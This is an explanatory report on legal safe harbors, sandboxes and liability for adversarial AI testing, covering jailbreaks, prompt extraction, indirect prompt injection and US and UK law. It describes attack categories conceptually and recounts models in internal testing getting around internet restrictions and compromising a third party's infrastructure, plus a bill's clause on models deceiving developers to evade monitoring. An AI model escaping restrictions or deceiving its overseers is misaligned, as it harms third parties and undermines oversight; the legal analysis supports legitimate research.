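# Regulatory Sandboxes and Legal Safe Harbors for Adversarial AI Safety Research

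## What adversarial AI research is and what legal relief can mean

Adversarial AI safety research means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, to find and report flaws. AI companies test their own products this way, and paid specialists, academics, charities and private individuals with a chatbot subscription test them too. Because testers use the same methods as attackers, they may breach a company's terms of service, an anti-hacking law or a law on forbidden material while doing work that most people would want done.

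Proposals to remove that risk mostly borrow from other fields. Regulatory sandboxes began in financial supervision. They are supervised, time-limited programmes in which admitted participants test a product under relaxed or clarified rules. A legal safe harbor is a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action, and software security researchers already rely on several. How much either would help an AI tester depends on who the tester is, what the test accesses or affects, and who might object to it.

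### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and model probing

In AI research, red-teaming is organised testing in which people act as attackers against a system. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team has the owner's authority to attack, but AI researchers use it without that requirement. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses it for outsiders' testing of released systems, with or without the developer's consent.

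Official definitions of AI red-teaming differ on the role of outside researchers. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. A shorter NIST entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, adds that the work often happens "in collaboration with developers of AI". *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls it "third-party safety and security evaluation". A researcher with no tie to the developer is therefore a marginal case under NIST's definition but the standard case under CISA's. A statute that protected "red-teaming" without defining it would invite disputes over whether it covered these researchers, whose position is the least secure.

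A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack, which a user of the system carries out through query access, meaning the ability to send the model questions and read its answers. The researcher logs in to an account as any customer would, without breaking in, and the dispute is over what he or she then types. Some experts doubt that this counts as red-teaming. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, reports their view that hostile prompting is closer to software stress testing.

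Model probing is a looser term for systematically questioning a model to learn what its developer has not disclosed. NIST's glossary names several varieties. Model extraction recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, and prompt extraction reveals the hidden instructions an application's designer gave the model. Probing creates different legal exposure from jailbreaking because it may uncover trade secrets, personal data or copyrighted text, whereas a jailbreak only produces an answer the developer wanted the model to refuse.

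### In-house, contracted and independent testers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts evaluators into first parties (the developers), second parties (their contractors) and third parties. Legal security declines steeply from first parties to third parties.

In-house testers have the developer's permission as part of their job, so its terms of service do not block their work and they will not lose their accounts for doing it. But the developer can only give permission for its own property. It cannot authorize testers to enter another company's servers or make illegal images.

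A contracted evaluator gets permission by agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most privileged version of this arrangement, in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unnoticed vulnerabilities. The paper recommends that such agreements settle access, confidentiality and independence in advance. The agreement can also include an explicit safe harbor that names the protected activities and the circumstances that end protection.

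These arrangements make researchers dependent on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the same complaint about evaluations that the company pays for and those it merely consents to. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, which widens access for a few organisations but lets the companies choose them.

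Independent researchers are testers whom the developer neither employs nor hires as contractors. The California report says they have advantages the other two groups cannot match: they number in the thousands, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial tie to the company. They also have the weakest legal footing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that leading companies' policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier work to identify access to the model, legal protection and institutional standing as the three conditions for consequential outside scrutiny. An independent researcher may have only access, which the developer can revoke.

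### Who can act against a researcher

Four parties can take action over an adversarial test. The developer can sue, or suspend the researcher's account without going to court. A third party can sue if the test touches its system or data. A prosecutor can bring criminal charges. A regulator can investigate, order changes or impose a penalty under the rules it administers.

*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists eight areas of US law that these parties might use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, allows both private lawsuits and prosecutions. So does Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Contract law is mostly useful to the developer, because the researcher accepted its terms of service when opening the account. The developer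 can also bring copyright, trade secret and defamation claims. The Wiretap Act protects people whose communications a test intercepts. Export controls involve a regulator, and privacy law may too. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other organisations, points out that it is not entirely clear when a researcher's access to personal data counts as a reportable breach.

A researcher can be liable without ending up in court. Park and Albert observe that companies often decline to sue researchers because lawsuits cost money and look bad, though a few may sue at a loss to deter others. Prosecutors also have wide discretion. But universities and other employers tend to be cautious even about research that is common and probably lawful, and their lawyers may know little about security work. A university's legal office can therefore stop a project before any of the four parties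 hears of it.

### Forms of relief

Each form of relief comes from a particular source and reaches only some of these parties.

| Form of relief | Who grants it | Whom it binds | Before or after the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | A legislature, or an agency under powers from the legislature | Courts, prosecutors and private claimants, but only under the law it amends | Exists beforehand; a court decides afterwards whether the conduct qualified |
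| Charging policy | A prosecuting authority | Its own prosecutors, as guidance; it creates no enforceable right | Published beforehand; prosecutors apply it afterwards |
| No-action letter | An agency or its staff | At most the agency or staff that issued it | Normally beforehand, on the applicant's description of the plan |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator | That regulator, towards admitted participants, while the programme lasts | Beforehand, by admission |
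| Company safe harbor | The developer | That company alone | Published beforehand; good faith is judged afterwards |
| Licensed access | The developer, sometimes relying on an accrediting body | The parties to the agreement | Beforehand, by vetting and contract |

A statutory exemption is the strongest of these within its own law but has no force outside it. An exemption from Section 1201, for example, does not block a claim for breach of contract. State legislatures have also been slow to create an exemption for AI testing. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the researcher-protection project Disclose.io, examined ten bills on frontier AI and found that all regulate developers and none contains a safe harbor for security research done with AI's help.

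The model example of a charging policy is the US Department of Justice's 2022 announcement that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department defined this as testing solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote safety. Its *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance is for "attorneys for the government", so state prosecutors and private plaintiffs remain free to take another view. The phrase "security flaw" also fits AI awkwardly, since a chatbot that can be talked into writing hate speech is faulty but hardly insecure in the usual sense. In January 2026, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported a warning that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

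No-action letters and sandboxes can offer relief only within the remit of the agency that provides them. A data-protection authority can say how it will treat a test under data-protection law, but it cannot ordinarily waive a criminal statute, and it has no control over whether a developer closes a researcher's account.

A company safe harbor is narrower in another way, because it does not waive anyone else's claims. HackerOne defines it as a statement that researchers acting in good faith will not face legal action "from that organization". The separate safe harbor for AI research that HackerOne (2026) announced in January covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. An organisation that adopts it may not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. A company safe harbor can still matter to a prosecutor, because liability under the CFAA depends largely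 on whether the owner authorised the access, and an owner who publishes an authorisation weakens the case for a charge over its own systems. Longpre and colleagues also distinguish a technical safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to suspend or throttle the accounts of good-faith researchers. Without it, researchers who are protected from a lawsuit may still lose the access they need to work.

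Licensed access means that testers are vetted before they receive permission. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors through graded certificates and offering safe harbors that apply only while an auditor follows established good practice.

Forms of legal relief involve a trade-off between open access and early certainty. An exemption, a charging policy or a company safe harbor is open to anyone who meets its conditions, including unknown researchers, but they learn for certain whether they are covered only if somebody objects. Longpre and colleagues count the delay as a strength, because a malicious user who claims to be a researcher must later justify the conduct and will fail. A letter, a sandbox place or a licence settles the question for a particular tester or plan before work starts, but somebody has to choose whom to admit, and those with the least standing are the most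 likely to be left out.

### Three test projects

Three hypothetical projects show how the pieces fit together.

In **Project A**, an unaffiliated researcher studies jailbreaks of a commercial chatbot through an ordinary paid account. The developer is the obvious opponent, since its terms probably forbid the work and it controls the account. The test involves nobody else's system. Prosecution is a risk only if anti-hacking law covers a customer who uses permitted access in a forbidden way. On its face, this is the case that the developer could resolve by itself, by offering both a legal and a technical safe harbor.

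**Project B.** A child-protection group tests whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material. The developer may welcome the test, but its consent offers little legal protection because a successful test creates material that criminal law forbids. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that a company's safe harbor covers civil claims and not crimes, and that protection for tests of illegal content might have to come from statute. Even reporting the result is risky if the report includes the image. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found guidance on such material in only one.

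**Project C.** A university team tests whether an AI agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, stays within its instructions. The agent may reach systems that belong to third parties. Charnock and colleagues recount that during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could authorise tests on its own machines but not an intrusion into another company's. Likewise, a promise to the university team from the agent's developer does not bind the owner of a server that the agent enters, and the team may not know beforehand who that owner will be.

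### Two questions for the evidence

The case for legal relief depends first on whether legal risk stops worthwhile research that would otherwise take place. If it does, the next step is to choose a suitable legal instrument, and projects A, B and C suggest that different projects may need different ones.

Legal texts show what each party could do to a researcher, but not how often anyone does it. The US Copyright Office's inquiry into an exemption from Section 1201 adds arguments that opponents had a chance to answer, but it covers only that statute. Case reports prove that suspensions or threats have happened, without giving a rate. Surveys come closer to measuring deterrence if they reach the people who were deterred, which is difficult. Longpre and colleagues conceded that their 2024 account came from researchers who had gone ahead and left out those who had given up. A scarcity of lawsuits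 is ambiguous for the same reason, since it could mean either that the danger is slight or that it deters people from doing the research.

The evidence about instruments also has gaps. Company policies record promises, but only their enforcement shows whether companies keep them. The closest precedent is software security, where researchers won protection and kept working, but much else changed in the field during the same years, which makes the effect of the protection hard to isolate. Records of no-action letters show who requests and receives them. Statistical studies of financial sandboxes have large samples, but they measure how well firms do, and regulators may have admitted firms that would have prospered anyway (a selection effect). Case studies can show that regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is possible in a sandbox, but not how common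 it is. The first AI sandboxes provide the most direct evidence on whether a researcher could use one, but they are few and recent.

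## What anti-hacking law and terms of service say about model testing

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to punish people who broke into government computers or machines holding national security or financial data. In 1996 it extended the law to any "protected computer", a term that now covers practically every machine on the internet, including the servers behind a commercial chatbot. The statute has no exemption for research (*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, 2025), so a tester's legal position depends on how judges read a few words about access and permission. Since 2020, courts have read those words narrowly in several important rulings, and companies that want to keep people out of their systems have relied more on contract law.

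### The elements of an offence

Section 1030(a)(2), on obtaining information, is the provision that most concerns model testers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on AI shopping agents, Judge Milan Smith listed the elements of a civil claim under it. The claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A prosecutor can bring the basic charge without proving the loss.

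A person acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to use a system, and "exceeds authorized access" if they have permission to use one part of it but enter another. Anyone who pays for a chatbot account has permission to use the chatbot, so arguments about jailbreaks are nearly always about whether the user exceeded authorized access.

Good motives do not protect a researcher from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) explains that courts ask only whether access was the defendant's conscious objective. A researcher who bypassed a login page to test a model would be liable even if the sole aim was to report the flaw. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers makes a federal prosecution less likely, but it does not change the elements of the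 offense.

Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage, which the Act defines broadly enough to include corrupting data or software and making a system or its contents unavailable. Courts generally do not count a leak alone as damage, according to Albert and colleagues. A prompt that gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions probably falls outside the main damage offence, but one that takes down the service or corrupts its stored data could qualify.

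### How three rulings narrowed the Act

Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a person could "exceed authorized access" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) just by breaking a website's written rules. Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) warned in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that, under the broader reading, a customer who tested a system in ways its terms prohibited might violate the CFAA. The risk depended on which federal circuit heard the case.

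Of the three rulings, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) has the facts closest to AI testing. Academics wanted to create fake accounts on job sites to check for discrimination, which the sites' terms forbade, and they sued the government before starting. The court ruled that violating a website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit of YouTube's recommendation system, relies on the ruling to defend its methods. However, the ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

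*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this probably did not violate the CFAA, because anyone could view the profiles without logging in. Sacharoff, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, called the decision a "bombshell". The court reached the same result in 2022. The ruling protects people who view pages open to everyone, so it does little for someone testing a chatbot that requires an account.

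The Supreme Court settled more of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A jury had convicted a police officer under the CFAA for searching a police database in return for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reasons. It described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or an area within it such as a file, folder or database. Someone who is allowed to enter and then misuses what is inside has not violated section 1030(a)(2).

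The Court did not hold that only technical barriers count as gates, which leaves some room to argue that a written rule can also be one. There is little room for that argument with ordinary websites. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says that, in practice, a CFAA claim is impossible if it rests only on a user's breach of a public site's terms.

### Whether a jailbreak goes through a closed gate

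A jailbreak usually violates the terms of service, but it also defeats a technical safeguard, and *Van Buren* is much less helpful on that second issue. Albert and colleagues describe a typical chatbot. A filter screens the user's prompt, the application adds hidden instructions (the system prompt), the model produces an answer, and a second filter screens the answer. The attack works only through the text box that every customer may use. Its legality depends on whether the components behind the text box are a separate "area" of the computer.

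Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two answers to whether getting round a model's safety filter with prompts violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some passages of the opinion are about entering an area, and a person who only types into the text box has entered nothing new. They compare the attacker to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into giving away a secret, which may be wrongful but is not breaking in. Other passages are about obtaining information from areas that are "off limits" and don't mention entry. If a safety filter can put information off limits, getting round the filter exceeds authorized access. Albert and colleagues conclude that there is a reasonable case that such attacks violate the Act, even in good-faith testing, but that courts could read it more narrowly.

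Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, takes the stricter view. He argues that under *Van Buren*, authorization depends on whether code blocks the user, and that because a safeguard is code, a user who deliberately defeats it has no authorization. He compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, an old attack in which specially written input makes a database reveal or change restricted records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr regards SQL injection as plainly illegal. But Kerr also distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and Kilovaty concedes that it is hard to tell which an AI safeguard is when ordinary users can sometimes talk their way past it.

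The comparison with databases is also weak because a language model processes the operator's instructions and outside text as a single stream, with no enforced boundary between them, as Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert from July 2026. That makes it hard to call the system prompt a separate area behind a gate, though an external filter looks more like a gate.

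Legal risk also depends on what the tester obtains. An attack on a database retrieves existing records, while a jailbroken chatbot composes a new answer. Kilovaty thinks this difference matters little, but the Court referred to information "located in particular areas of the computer", which hardly describes text that did not exist before the prompt. Hidden instructions and memorised training data did exist beforehand. Oddly, a researcher who extracts them therefore probably runs more risk under the CFAA, which concerns access to information, than one who gets a model to write something dangerous.

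The Act fits indirect attacks worst. In these attacks, the tester plants an instruction in a web page or email that someone else's AI system later reads. Albert and colleagues observe that the person who accesses the computer is then an innocent user who doesn't intend the attack. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* makes the related point that the attacker never passes through any gate. A planted instruction that damages a system could still raise the separate question of liability under section 1030(a)(5).

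Developers may describe prompts as hacking when it serves their interests. In 2024, OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms, as part of a request that a court dismiss some of the newspaper's copyright claims. Because OpenAI made the accusation in its defence and not as a CFAA claim, it reveals something about the company's attitude but doesn't clarify the law. In 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still called the Act's application to attacks on AI a significant open question.

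### Contract, account closure and trade secrets

Conduct that no longer counts as hacking can still be a breach of contract. According to the same 2025 paper, *Van Buren* reduced the criminal risk for many kinds of research, but contract and trespass claims then began to take its place. hiQ, for example, had won on the CFAA at the appeals court, but in November 2022 the trial judge ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

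A developer who sues a jailbreak researcher for breach of contract must show that the researcher accepted terms forbidding the conduct and then went ahead, but need not prove that the researcher bypassed an access barrier. The remedy is weaker, because contract damages compensate for loss, and a researcher who reports a flaw privately has usually caused the developer little loss beyond staff time. Trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property, suits a test that floods a server with automated queries better than a test of a few conversations.

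Closing a researcher's account is easier than suing, because the developer doesn't have to prove anything in court. It also changes the researcher's legal position if they come back. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA because it kept sending messages through Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. A banned researcher who registers again under another name has the same problem. Because the developer has withdrawn permission, a dispute over terms starts to look like access without authorization.

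Trade-secret claims are a risk mainly for model probing. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer would have to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the researcher got it by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, so both sides could rely on the Act in a dispute over a system prompt. The developer would call a deceptive prompt misrepresentation, and the researcher would call it reverse engineering, since it studies a product by using it. Bush and Gray treat such attacks as an emerging trade-secret risk. A developer would have a much weaker claim over an ordinary jailbreak, which produces an answer the developer never wanted to exist.

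### AI agents that enter other people's systems

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first federal appeals court decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop on a user's behalf. The browser runs on the user's machine, and the agent sends screenshots of pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, and in November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. A trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, calling the question close.

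On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Smith reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the agent is a tool, not a person. The court therefore had to identify the person behind the access, and on the evidence that was the user. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to gaining entry. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers accomplices to a federal crime.

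The court kept its ruling narrow. It left open whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would itself gain access, and it did not rule on tort claims. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading the ruling as protection for AI agents in general, because it depended heavily on which computer communicated with which. Anti-circumvention claims under Section 1201 remain possible.

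The court identified the user as the one who entered Amazon's computers. This is troubling for research teams, because a university group that gives an agent its task is in the user's position. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable. Judge Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose shoppers to criminal liability on these facts. But those shoppers were visiting their own accounts, unlike an agent that strays into a stranger's server.

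The court also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed its users a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had accepted.

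### State frontier laws and the federal bill

The new state laws on frontier AI do not change the rules on access, but they may affect what developers let users do. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* reviews ten measures in seven states. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had each enacted one by August 2026. These laws require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None of the ten measures gives researchers a safe harbor, but none creates an offence or liability for them either. The harms they address are far larger than anything ordinary research could cause. Most of the measures that name cyberattacks cover only incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

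Connecticut's law is the only one that includes lack of permission in its definition of a cyberattack. The term covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and only when that access corrupts data or disrupts a system. A test with the owner's consent is therefore not a cyberattack, which helps contracted testers but not independent ones. Under such a definition, developers can also refuse independent tests or treat them as misuse.

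Disclose.io argues that the laws push developers towards stricter filters, though it labels this as an inference rather than something the texts state. It reasons that developers must write a safety framework that tracks the risk of cyberattacks, and that they must mitigate any risk they track. The mitigation will be blunt, it argues, because a security researcher's request looks the same as an attacker's. NIST conceded this last point in a 2025 draft on misuse, writing that beneficial research and malicious activity "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. The draft proposes request filters, monitoring of user accounts and earlier access for verified organisations.

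It is plausible that legislation makes AI developers' filters stricter, but the evidence is thin. Disclose.io's best example is the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, after which Hugging Face's own investigators found that commercial AI systems blocked their requests for help. This happened in July 2026, before the Connecticut, New York and Illinois laws took effect, so it shows that filters already obstruct legitimate security work but not that legislation made them stricter. Disclose.io says that the bills did not create the filters and only give developers a reason not to loosen them. It proposes adding a sentence to each bill saying that nothing in it requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. This would reassure company lawyers but do little for jailbreak researchers, who test the developer's own model without its permission.

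A federal bill could replace the state definitions. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Like the state laws, it regulates developers, and Disclose.io found no provision for security research in it. The bill counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk, but its 22 definitions do not include "cyberattack", so Connecticut's distinction between authorised and unauthorised access would be lost. It makes one allowance for testing. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, that counts as a safety incident unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. As of late August, Congress had scheduled no hearing on the bill.

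### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law is stricter on paper. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors need not prove loss, or even that the attempt succeeded. Under section 17, access is unauthorised unless the person has consent to access "of the kind in question". A prosecutor could argue that consent to chat with a model is not consent to attack it. *Van Buren* made that sort of argument much harder in the United States. A researcher who had read terms forbidding jailbreaks would also struggle to deny knowing that the access was unauthorised.

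Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for good-faith research. The Home Office began reviewing the Act in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. As with the US Justice Department's charging policy, how much this would help AI testers would depend on whether the wording covers models that give harmful answers.

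### Projects A and C under these laws

The researcher in Project A has a valid account, so a claim of access without authorization fails. A claim of exceeding authorized access would require a court to treat the model's safeguards as a gate, and the Ninth Circuit's use of the rule of lenity makes that less likely in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters. A civil claim also requires $5,000 of loss. Albert and colleagues note that *Van Buren* tied loss to technological harm, which an answer that breaks the model's rules does not obviously cause. The legal risk under anti-hacking law is therefore low for an ordinary jailbreak, higher if the project extracts hidden instructions or training data, and higher still if the researcher returns after a ban.

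If the terms forbid jailbreaks, Project A almost certainly breaches the contract. The most likely consequence is a closed account. A threatening letter is less likely, and a lawsuit is much less likely than either. The developer's written permission would remove nearly all of this risk.

Project C is riskier, and much depends on what the agent does. If it only reads public pages, a CFAA claim is weak under *hiQ*. If it acts through the team's own account on a shopping site that bans AI agents, the main problem is the site's terms, as Amazon's change of tactics suggests. The risk is most serious if the agent gets past a login or exploits a flaw to enter a system where the team has no account. The team has no authorization to access that system, and after *Amazon v. Perplexity* a court would look for the person behind the agent.

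The team's best defence would then be that it did not act intentionally. Section 1030(a)(2) punishes intentional access, and a team that told its agent to stay inside a test environment can argue that it intended the opposite of an intrusion. The defence would weaken if the researchers had instructed the agent to look for ways onto the live internet, and it would fail if they watched it enter a stranger's server and let it continue. It would also do little against a negligence claim, which does not require intent. The server's owner could easily spend more than $5,000 investigating the break-in, enough to meet the CFAA's threshold for a civil claim. The safest design is to run the agent against imitation websites on the university's own machines, though the test then shows less about how the agent would behave on the real internet.

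## The Copyright Office's examination of the case for an exemption

Between June 2023 and October 2024, the US Copyright Office considered a request from researchers for an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks. The researchers bore the burden of proof. Trade groups opposed the request, and several parts of the federal government commented on it. The Office accepted that testing AI systems was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but it refused the exemption because the researchers had not shown that Section 1201 was hindering their work.

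### Section 1201 and the three-year procedure

Congress enacted Section 1201 in 1998 to help copyright owners fight piracy. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and the case for an AI exemption depended on how those terms are defined. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is the standard example. The ban can apply even when the person then uses the work lawfully.

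The Act has permanent exemptions for a few activities, including encryption research and security testing. For other lawful uses, Congress created what a House committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can lift the ban for particular classes of works on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must first consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The Librarian granted two exemptions in 2000 and more than two dozen in 2024. Each lasts three years unless renewed, and none permits the sale of circumvention tools.

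The burden of proof falls on the applicants. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendations, lists four requirements. The class must include some copyrighted works, and the proposed use must be likely to be noninfringing. Users must be suffering harm now, or be more likely than not to suffer it within three years, and the ban on circumvention must be the cause. The evidence must be "real, tangible, and concrete", so inconvenience and speculation do not count.

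### How a petition on bias grew

The AI proposal, known as Class 4, began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss. He asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearings.

HackerOne, the firm OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, a coalition that campaigns for legal protection of security research, soon asked for a broader exemption that would cover research into many kinds of harmful output, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI systems that do not generate content. The Council first called the work "alignment" research, but adopted "trustworthiness" after a group of academics, several of whom had co-written the 2024 safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues, preferred it as the broader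 and more familiar term.

An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but supporters of the proposed exemption doubted that it would protect someone who showed that a model discriminates by race or can produce abuse imagery, since neither is clearly a security flaw. They named three technical barriers to such work: accounts that a company can revoke, limits on how fast a user may send queries, and safeguards against harmful output. They argued that researchers often had to bypass these barriers, and that some had given up projects for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action.

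Three groups opposed the exemption: ACT, an association of app developers; the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. No AI developer filed an opposition under its own name. The opponents argued that the exemption could cover any Blu-ray player with an AI feature, and that it was premature while Congress and the agencies were still working on AI policy. Their most damaging point was that the researchers had not identified a digital lock. The speaker for Joint Creators II told the April 2024 hearing that an exemption would not help if terms of service were stopping projects, because "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

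The researchers had support inside government. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office in April 2024 stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI, and Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. Neither letter seems to have affected the outcome, since the Register agreed that the research was valuable but the researchers lacked evidence about causation.

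NTIA (2024) went further and backed an exemption modelled on the one for security research. But it also doubted that several of the listed barriers fell under Section 1201. If the Register agreed, NTIA wanted her to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty was itself a burden on research. It had noticed in earlier proceedings that neither side has much incentive to explore whether a technique counts as circumvention; a researcher who wants an exemption must first argue that the work is illegal without one.

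### What counts as circumvention

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, narrowed the class to fit the evidence before assessing the three barriers. She considered only generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because nearly all the examples concerned services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. She also considered only testing without the company's permission. The Hacking Policy Council's draft had covered tests that the system's owner authorised, but a researcher with permission would not need an exemption.

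A login page is an access control, and a researcher who hacked through one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers described signing up in the usual way and then breaking the terms of service, or opening a new account after a ban. Most trial courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user has no right to use them. The Register agreed, but added that she was not approving the conduct. A banned researcher who opens a new account therefore probably does not violate Section 1201, but under *Facebook v. Power Ventures* may still violate the CFAA, the anti-hacking law.

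A rate limit makes users stop querying for a while, but it does not require them to supply anything to gain access. Software that waits longer after each error message complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write it. The Register thought switching between IP addresses was probably not circumvention either, but she had little evidence on this and relied mainly on one trial court's ruling.

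The Register divided the safeguards into external filters, hidden instructions to the model, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. She found that none of them effectively controls access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts passes through them without any special key. In one study that the researchers cited, OpenAI's filters also missed 60% of phishing-related content, even without an attack. Filters may have improved since, but her main argument would still hold, because even a strict filter lets ordinary users in.

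She added that a jailbreak would probably not be circumvention even if safeguards did control access. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, and the prompt does not disable or remove anything. An attack that adds a string of seemingly random characters to a forbidden request came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this impairs a model's training any more than clever wording does. She also considered fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on the customer's own data. Researchers had found that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm, which suggested to her that safety training is not an access control.

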